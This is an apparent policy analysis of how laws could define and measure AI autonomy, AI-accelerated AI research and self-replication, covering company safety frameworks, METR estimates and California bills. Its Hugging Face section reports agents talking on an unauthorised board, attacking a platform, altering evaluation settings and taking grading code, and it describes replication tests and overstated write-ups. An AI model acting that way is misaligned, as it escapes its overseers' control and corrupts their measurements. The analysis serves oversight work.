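The Hugging Face researchers called their top level "fully autonomous" and argued that nobody should develop such agents. A statute that used their definition would cover software that writes a ten-line script and runs it while its user watches. If it used Feng and colleagues' top level instead, it would cover that software only when the user had stopped approving its actions.

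Lassiter and Bent distinguish autonomy, which they describe as the capacity to operate without external guidance, from "temporal coherence", an agent's ability to keep its memory and intentions consistent over time. An agent could have much of one and little of the other. A thermostat runs for years without guidance but has no plan to follow, while a research assistant may follow a complicated plan for weeks but ask for instructions every hour. Lawmakers concerned about the combination of long-term planning and lack of supervision would need to test for both.

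Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to measure how much human involvement an agent needs, which they call an assisted evaluation. The tester runs the same tasks several times, allowing a person to help a little more each time, and records the least help with which the agent reaches a set pass mark. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| What the person may do | Tasks completed out of 100 |
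|---|---|
| Watch, and stop the agent in an emergency | 48 |
| Approve or reject risky steps | 55 |
| Answer the agent's questions | 72 |
| Share the work | 86 |

This agent needs someone to share the work if the pass mark is 80, but only someone to answer questions if it is 70. As with the time horizon, a law would have to specify the tasks and the pass mark. It would also have to specify the kind of helper, because an expert might do most of the work while supposedly answering questions, and a novice might approve a step that makes the task fail. The tester could write standard answers in advance or use a second AI model as the helper, which would make the test easier to repeat but less like real use.

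Although the assisted evaluation comes from a theory about design, it measures an ability, which is how well the agent manages with limited help. A regulator could use the result to set a minimum level of supervision, so that the agent in the example could not run in a hospital with less help than it needs to reach the pass mark. An agent that needs no help would then qualify for the highest autonomy certificate. Under the proposal in *Science*, the same result would make it the strongest candidate for a ban, because the danger there is that the agent pursues a goal effectively against people's wishes, rather than that it makes mistakes.

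## Thresholds and tests for AI that improves AI

A time horizon describes how well one model does a set of tasks. Lawmakers who worry about recursive self-improvement also want to know how much AI contributes to making better AI. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research, but it gives no figure. The leading companies have tried to be more specific in their frontier safety frameworks, which list the AI abilities that will lead a company to add safeguards. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California now requires large developers to publish and follow one, so a company's own wording can gain legal force.

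### A researcher's work or the speed of progress

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) all use two kinds of threshold for automated AI research. One compares AI with the people who do the research, and the other compares the speed of AI progress with that of an earlier period.

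| Threshold | Compared with researchers' work | Compared with past progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of "any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
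| Anthropic | A model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Twice the baseline pace, with AI plausibly behind a substantial part of the increase |

The speed thresholds differ widely. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's, and it could argue either way about whether it had reached Google's.

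In principle, a tester can compare a model's work with a researcher's before release. But full automation is a demanding standard, and AI could speed up research greatly before a model meets it. If AI did 95 per cent of the work and people did the rest, the same staff might do up to twenty times as much, yet the model would not have replaced them. In May, METR (2026) raised a similar objection to Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of this kind, arguing that the case overlooked a large acceleration before full automation.

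A speed threshold would catch that acceleration, but it describes a company over many months rather than a particular model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report published with the model) stated on 9 November that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic told American securities regulators that the company had met it. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's policy applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling, and the filing relied on what the company expected from future models. A statute that imposed duties on "any model that doubles the pace of AI research" would not have applied to any model.

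### How the wording changed

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set its High level for autonomy at open-ended machine-learning work that would take one of the company's engineers more than a month. The 2025 version replaced this with a comparison to a good mid-career engineer working as an assistant. The earlier criterion is easier to test because the work can be timed, while managers could disagree about how much such an engineer contributes.

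In February 2025, Google DeepMind defined substantial acceleration as, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. By September, it was comparing progress with "historical rates" and no longer gave a multiple.

Anthropic has rewritten its thresholds more often. In March 2025, it split one research threshold in two, according to its announcement, quoted in AI for Less Suffering's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one was two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

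Version 3.0, in February 2026, kept the threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, but Anthropic found that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified in April that it meant the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. By July, the threshold referred to the entire research staff instead of an entry-level researcher, and the baseline had changed too. Anthropic now compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

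The choice of baseline can decide whether progress counts as having doubled. Suppose a company's models gained an average of 10 points a year before AI helped much with research, and 14 points a year in the best stretch of that period. Progress of 22 points a year would be more than double the average but well under double the best stretch.

Human inventions could also trigger a test that compares the pace of progress only with a past average. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This near-doubling came well before AI agents could do much research. Anthropic's policy addresses this with a test of whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, but that is much harder to determine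 than whether the pace has doubled.

The consequences of crossing the threshold have also become milder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, meeting the threshold for automated research commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in a separate roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Those goals include recording critical development work and using AI to monitor staff and AI systems for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but, as Zinner notes, does not promise to adopt them alone.

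### How companies decide whether a model has crossed

Companies began with benchmarks. For Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems from METR, and reported a total score well below its "alert threshold", which is set lower than the capability threshold itself. In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 20 problems that had each delayed an OpenAI project by at least a day, and the model solved about 2 per cent. Scores this low are good evidence that a model cannot automate research, but high scores would be much weaker evidence that it can, because a model may do well on well-defined problems and still be unable to run a project.

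Anthropic reached that difficulty first, when its models came close to full marks on its research benchmarks. In November 2025, it surveyed 18 employees who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, although their median estimate was that it had doubled their productivity. In February 2026, 5 of 16 employees said Opus 4.6 could already replace such a researcher or probably could within three months. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. They may well have misread the question, but if a company follows up only with people whose answers would cross the threshold, it can only lower the number who say the threshold has been crossed.

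METR concluded that the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also cited its own research on how badly people estimate AI's effects on their work. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with the tools.

A regulator might naturally ask for another trial like that one, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) had trouble running one because many programmers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to stay away, which biases the measured speed-up downwards. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

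During 2026, Anthropic turned to estimating its overall pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimates in Anthropic's system cards rose from at least 1.5 times the earlier rate for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. The company's August risk report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the unredacted version, Anthropic also conceded that it might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

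A difference of 0.03 is far too small for any of these methods to measure. The published wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its own limit.

Anthropic announced in its prospectus for a public share sale that it had met the threshold, and Zinner found no separate statement on the company's policy page or in its newsroom at the time. The prospectus did not identify the future models it relied on or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them. Securities law penalises companies for misleading investors, which may be why the disclosure appeared in the prospectus. The example suggests that a legal duty to keep a statement accurate could produce disclosures even when nobody agrees on the measurement.

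### How far the thresholds are quantified

In December 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI assessed 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

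SaferAI scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Other industries define this as a probability combined with a severity, such as the chance per year of an accident that kills a given number of people. The AI frameworks often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. SaferAI also looked for paired thresholds, where a measured level of danger requires a measured level of protection. Anthropic's doubling of progress could serve as the measured level of danger, but a promise to pursue security goals is not a measurable level of protection.

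These scores partly reflect SaferAI's choice of standard. Aviation engineers have decades of accident records, but nobody has comparable data on automated research. The study also judged whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the frameworks could have been much more precise without new science.

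### Asking AI to do research

Outside researchers have tested research ability more directly. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model's score was the share of the human method's gain that its own method achieved. For example, if the human method raised accuracy by 10 points, a model whose method raised it by 1.5 points would score 15 per cent.

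OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored exactly that, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 2 per cent, although Epoch AI let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method in training.

A regulator would face the same problem with any test of invention. Once a method is public, later models will learn about it, and the test begins to measure memory. The regulator would need a steady supply of important unpublished discoveries, and the discoverers would have to keep them secret until the test was over.

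*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes a test in which AI agents worked on two research questions from papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The original researchers judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) relays the reasons. The agents were poor at choosing which hypotheses to test and which evidence would settle a question, and they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again.

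Both studies are small, covering one invention and two questions respectively, and researchers marking an AI's attempt at their own project may judge it too harshly. But the results fit Anthropic's own report that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

### An outside look at one company's progress

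The most detailed evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

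Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The part of this conclusion that METR could publish relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
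| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A legal limit of two would fall inside both ranges, so the company and a regulator could each produce a defensible analysis that supported its side. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

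METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra unit, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. AI would then have raised the pace by two thirds, from 1.2 to 2. That could satisfy Anthropic's condition that automation explain a substantial part of a doubling, but not a statute that applied only when AI itself had doubled the pace.

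Other evaluators cannot check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. Even the published index is hard to reproduce, since Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the research group. The concern behind the redactions is legitimate, because a regulator might also want to keep instructions for faster AI research from spreading. A statute could give a government office the unredacted evidence under a duty of confidentiality, as tax authorities already get confidential accounts.

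### Why the results disagree

A model that invents only 2 per cent of a training method can still help a company double its speed, because AI can speed up research a great deal without having any good ideas. Suppose one in every twenty ideas a company tests is useful, and its staff have time to test 100 a year. They find five improvements. If coding agents let them test 200, they find ten, even though people thought of every one. An Anthropic researcher described a similar effect to METR, recalling that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them.

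Surveys produce larger numbers because respondents estimate the effect on their own work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, it would be consistent with a doubling of overall progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it.

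The effect of AI assistance shrinks at each step from a programmer's output to the quality of the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated what eight times more code would mean for a researcher's total output, assuming the code was as good as before. In the simplest version, coding used to take half a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else. Total output then grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

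Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, covers the remaining steps from more research work to faster AI progress. Better training methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, 2.8 times as much work makes discoveries come about 1.7 (2.8^0.5) times as fast. Models also improve through growth in training compute, which AI does not directly speed up. If that growth accounts for a third of progress, the overall pace is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1.7, or about 1.5 times what it was.

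| What someone measures | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 8 times |
| A researcher's total output | 2.8 times |
| Speed of finding better training methods | 1.7 times |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.5 times |

All four figures describe the same hypothetical company, but a ban on AI that "more than doubles the speed of research" would cover it only under the first two measures.

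Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from the overall pace of progress to how much researchers have sped up. If the overall pace has doubled and training compute has grown no faster than before, researchers must be finding better methods about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Their work must increase by roughly the square of that factor, and each new discovery also gets harder to make, so she estimates that researchers would need to be sped up perhaps tenfold. This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in the polls, and she concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted evidence, and she calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

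Her calculation assumes that researchers and computing power can partly replace each other. If a company has little computing power to spare for experiments, extra work by AI helps much less. To convert one measure into another, a regulator would need to know whether a shortage of computing power is limiting a company's experiments, but companies treat their use of computing power as a trade secret.

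### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that copies itself to another computer is easier to detect than one that speeds up research, because the second copy is either running or not. Copying is not self-improvement, since the copy is no better than the original, but many proposed bans mention the two together.

The UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, in April 2025. The tasks cover getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on more than half of the task families given ten attempts at each task. It could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights from a poorly defended server, but it struggled with identity checks and with setting up a lasting copy. In December 2025, the institute reported that success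 rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. Agents in late 2026 can complete much longer tasks, so those figures are probably a minimum.

Giving a model ten attempts would be misleading in a test of office work, but it may suit a test of replication, where a single success may be enough. Testing each step separately can also misrepresent a model's ability to complete the whole process. A model with an 80 per cent chance at each of four steps has only a 41 per cent chance of completing all four, unless it can retry the ones that fail. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China tested the complete process under easy conditions. They gave two openly available models a harness and a computer that already held their weights. One model made a working copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. The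 researchers announced that AI had crossed a red line, while the British institute concluded a few months later that the models it tested posed no credible threat. The results are compatible because copying files on an unguarded computer is much easier than escaping from a company and paying for a server. A statute that banned AI "capable of self-replication" would have to specify how well defended the computers in the test should be.

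### Routine development or recursive self-improvement

Any AI company could be said to use AI to improve AI, so a ban needs a way to exempt ordinary software development. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that companies have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Some companies call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

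The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a programme on recursive self-improvement with a grant of $875,000. It notes that nobody has agreed on which signals should prompt closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who leads the programme, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. These questions concern how a company arranges the work as well as what its model can do. It makes sense to consider the arrangement, because a model with the same weights can be part of either kind of development.

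Three hypothetical arrangements at one company show where a legal line might fall. In the first, an engineer asks an agent to write the code for an experiment. In the second, the agent designs and runs a week of experiments, and the engineer decides which results go into the next model. In the third, the agent also makes that decision, trains the new model and hands its work over to that model, while staff receive a report. Most people would call the first routine and the third recursive self-improvement. The second is harder to classify, and it may be the most common. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

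A drafter could set the threshold by whether a person approves each change that goes into the next model. An inspector could check this from the company's records, and it would separate the second arrangement from the third. But a reviewer who approves 500 changes a day supervises very little, and a company would have an incentive to keep one just for the record. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". An inspector could therefore check which steps had replaced a person's decision with an automated score, and whether people ever overruled the score. If a reviewer had rejected none of 10,000 changes, their approval would be weak evidence of supervision.

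### A coefficient of self-improvement

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace such judgements with a number. He defines a self-improvement coefficient, written κ, as the capability a system gains for each unit of resources:

κ = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*R*₂ − *R*₁)

Here *C* is a capability index between 0 and 1, and *R* is the total cost of resources up to that point. The index combines scores for ten properties, including autonomy, planning, memory and self-revision. Chojecki has illustrated the scale only with synthetic data, so no one knows how a real agent would score.

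Suppose an agent's index rises from 0.50 to 0.56 in a month. The agent commits $20,000 to experiments on its own initiative, and staff spend another $80,000 on supervising it and on experiments they ordered. The score of an unchanged copy of the agent also rises, from 0.50 to 0.52, because the websites used in the test have become more reliable. The coefficient per $10,000 could be 0.03, 0.02, 0.006 or 0.004, depending on whether the copy's gain is subtracted and whether the staff's spending is counted.

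| | Counting all $100,000 | Counting the agent's $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gain of 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| Gain beyond the unchanged copy, 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

With a legal cut-off of 0.01, the agent would be covered if the regulator counted only the agent's own spending, but exempt if it counted all spending. Chojecki's paper supports both ways of counting. Its summary refers to resources the agent itself initiates, but its formula counts all costs, including human operators' time. He subtracts the gain of an unchanged copy when he scores self-revision, but not in the formula for κ.

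Counting all costs would also make the rule easy to evade. If the company spent another $100,000 on useless experiments, the first figure in the table would fall from 0.006 to 0.003, even though what the agent had learned to do would be the same. Counting only the agent's spending would prevent this, but the regulator would then have to decide who initiated an experiment that the agent proposed and an engineer approved.

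The coefficient measures efficiency, whereas most people who fear self-improvement worry about speed. If one company's agent gains 0.01 in a month for $10,000 and another's gains 0.10 in a month for $1 million, the first has a coefficient ten times higher, although the second is improving ten times as fast. Chojecki also describes a version per unit of time, which equals κ multiplied by the rate of spending. A law meant to limit the pace of improvement would need to use that version or limit the gain itself.

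The index can be misleading at both ends of its range. Because it multiplies the scores, a system with a zero on any property that counts has an index of zero. A software agent that scores 0 on self-revision and 0.6 on everything else therefore has an index of 0. If it makes one small useful change to its own tools that raises its self-revision score to 0.1, its index jumps to about 0.46 under Chojecki's weights for software. Near the top of the scale, a very capable agent has little room left to gain, so its coefficient shrinks just as the agent becomes more worrying. Chojecki suggests converting the index to odds to correct this, but that would not fix the jump from zero.

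A regulator would therefore have to decide which capability test to use, which costs to count and how to treat human help before choosing a cut-off. Chojecki leaves the cut-off open, asking only that someone publish it before measurement begins. For his level of "self-improving AI", the coefficient need only stay above zero for seven days in one field. The agent must also have some record of revising itself, perform stably for a week without human repairs, and reach minimum scores on other properties, such as 0.6 for autonomy and 0.5 for planning. An agent that met those other conditions could qualify after a week of very small gains.

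## California's bills: limits on research computing and on the use of new models

California, the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has moved faster than Congress. Its first law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. On 7 December, the first day of a new legislative session, state lawmakers introduced 21 more AI measures, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Three concern AI that improves AI. AB 1 would require developers to assess the risk before using a model, SB 27 would limit the computing power they use for research and delay their own use of new models, and SB 11 would temporarily halt the work. The Legislature can start considering them in January 2027.

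### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company must publish basic information about a new frontier model before releasing it, and must report serious incidents to the state. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally. The company chooses the capability thresholds in the framework, and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

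The law defines catastrophic risk mainly by the amount of harm. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Under that wording, autonomy is a matter of conduct, so a court would ask whether anyone was supervising the model during the attack and would not need to know how long the model can work alone in general.

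### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in was the first serious test of the reporting duty. It began while OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, which says that five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

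SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" and gives a developer 15 days after discovering one to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

| Incident under SB 53 | The events of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No known deaths, and no known loss near $1 billion |
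| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

On the fourth condition, the state could argue that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests does not apply. OpenAI could answer that the agents' pursuit of a better score is not evidence of a greater risk to 50 lives. Under the last condition, both sides would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that did not happen. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of AB 1 by its author's office, concludes that it is "unclear" whether the break-in or any other incident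 of the past year met the threshold.

A trigger based on ability could have applied before the break-in. For example, a law could require a company to isolate any model that passes a specified test of hacking skill, whether or not the model has attacked anyone. The state would need a test, a pass mark and a tester it could trust, and the law would burden companies whose models hack well but never misbehave.

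A trigger based on conduct needs no such test, because logs and messages show which computers the agents entered and who had authorised them to do so. This evidence exists only after the event, so the trigger suits reports and investigations much better than precautions. It also depends on what the company notices. SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that watches its agents closely will have more to report than a careless one, and may look worse as a result. Bauer-Kahan's office observes that the public knows about many of the recent incidents only because companies chose to disclose them.

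SB 53 has a gap because it requires harm in addition to the conduct. American aviation rules avoid this by listing events that must be reported. An airline must notify investigators of a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls even if nobody is hurt, because the next such event may kill people. A comparable AI rule could require a report whenever an agent enters a computer that its developer did not authorise it to use. The rule would need a minimum level of seriousness to exclude cases such as an agent opening the wrong shared folder.

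California was able to sue OpenAI without a reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in November 2026, claiming that the company had not adequately secured and monitored its models during testing, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose the episode promptly. If the case reaches judgment, a court will decide after the fact what adequate security required, which makes the requirement a standard in Kaplow's terms. Until then, other developers will have to guess what it requires.

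### AB 1: lower thresholds and evaluators inside the company

AB 1 would turn SB 53 into a stricter law with wider coverage. SB 27 would add separate limits for the biggest spenders.

| | SB 53, in force | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a covered model | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Company test for the strictest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | Over $1 billion in 12 months on frontier AI research and development |
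| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Assess models before internal use and accept state-assigned evaluators | Keep research computing under a cap and wait before using new models for research |

The 400-billion-parameter model discussed under the EU's threshold took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so it would be a frontier model under AB 1 but not under SB 53. The change from revenue to research spending also affects which companies the duties apply to. A laboratory with no customers that spends $300 million a year on research escapes SB 53's strictest duties but would be subject to AB 1's. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $80 million on research is subject to SB 53's strictest duties but would escape AB 1's.

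The bill would add the loss-of-control events of summer 2026 to the list of reportable incidents and give developers 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. AB 1 would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, as Lost Coast Outpost reports.

One serious injury is a low threshold for a catastrophe. If 500 million people use a model and each has a one in 100 million chance per year of being seriously injured through it, the developer should expect five such injuries a year. Unless the list of dangerous conduct stays narrow, every popular frontier model could qualify. But companies can estimate the chance of a single injury much more reliably than the chance of an accident that harms 50 people at once, for which they have no record. Covering a model needlessly would do limited harm if it led to an assessment, and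 more if it allowed the state to order a shutdown.

AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the two larger bills. Developers would have to assess their models for that risk before using them internally as well as before release. This would also cover models that are never released, which laws about products on the market miss. Whatever wording the final bill uses, the definition of self-improvement would matter less than it does in the Sanders–Casar ban. Compute and spending determine which companies AB 1 covers, so an uncertain definition would lead to disputes over what a risk assessment must contain, rather than over whether someone goes to prison.

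The definition would matter more in an emergency. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Cal OES could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. A company disputing the order might well argue that its research was not recursive self-improvement.

The state-assigned evaluators may prove the bill's most useful provision for this subject. They would work inside large developers, where they could see how a company organizes its research and how much of it people still direct.

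### How SB 27 would slow research

The main limits in Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, apply without the developer having to measure what its AI can do. The fullest analysis of the bill is *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They make many criticisms of the bill, though they support it and have advised Secure AI Project, one of its co-sponsors.

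The limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and has spent more than $1 billion over the past 12 months on frontier AI research and development, including computing and staff pay. The bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

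From 1 April 2027, these companies could use no more than a fixed percentage of their computing for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that help with either. The bill does not yet state the percentage.

The other limit is a waiting period, which starts when the developer last changes a frontier model's weights. During this period, the developer may train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work. It may not use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to materially improve frontier AI designs or training methods. The length of the waiting period is also blank.

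If the waiting period is 90 days and a company finishes a model on 1 April, customers could use the model the next day, but the company's own researchers would have to wait until 30 June. If engineers adjusted the weights on 15 June, the waiting period would restart and last until 13 September. A company would probably set aside an unchanged copy for its researchers, so the bill needs to specify whether a copy with different weights is a separate model with its own waiting period.

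The waiting period slows progress most if research becomes very fast. Suppose each generation of models helps to build the next. If building a generation takes six months, a three-month wait lengthens the cycle to nine months and cuts the number of generations per year by a third. If automation shortens the work to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle to four months and cuts the number by three quarters. The real delay would be smaller, since a company could keep working with its previous model while it waited. Lifland and colleagues see the two limits as complementary because the cap slows research at once, while the wait slows it most after AI has taken over the work.

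Becker's approach is attractive because it relies on facts that are easier to establish than Anthropic's acceleration, which METR had difficulty measuring. A company knows how many chips it has, how much it spends, and what day it last changed a model. An inspector could check all three against purchase records, accounts and computer logs.

In July 2027, Cal OES would gain powers that Mowshowitz expects could include speed limits and even absolute limits on how far capabilities advance. According to Focal News, Cal OES could act after finding that AI was accelerating at a pace that might threaten security or developers' control over their systems. To make that finding, it would again need a way to measure the pace. Covered companies would have to publish monthly reports covering their models' capabilities, how they divide their computing power, and surveys of how much AI helps their employees.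 The surveys are the weakest of these measures, as the polls of Anthropic's staff showed.

### Counting chips

A cap on the share of computing works only if all developers measure the share the same way. SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could choose the method and assign chips to tasks in whatever way gives the lowest figure.

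Take a company with 100,000 identical chips, of which 40,000 do research and 60,000 serve customers. By number of chips, the research share is 40 per cent. But the number of operations a chip can perform per second depends on how precisely it stores each number. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and companies often use the less precise format when serving customers. If this company counts its serving chips at twice the speed, the research share becomes

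40,000 / (40,000 + 2 × 60,000) = 25 per cent.

It could also count the operations that the chips actually perform. Serving chips often spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating. If the research chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed and the serving chips 10 per cent, and both have the same rating, the share is

(40,000 × 0.4) / (40,000 × 0.4 + 60,000 × 0.1) = 73 per cent.

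| What the company counts | Research share | Allowed under a 30 per cent cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40 per cent | No |
| Rated operations, with serving chips at double speed | 25 per cent | Yes |
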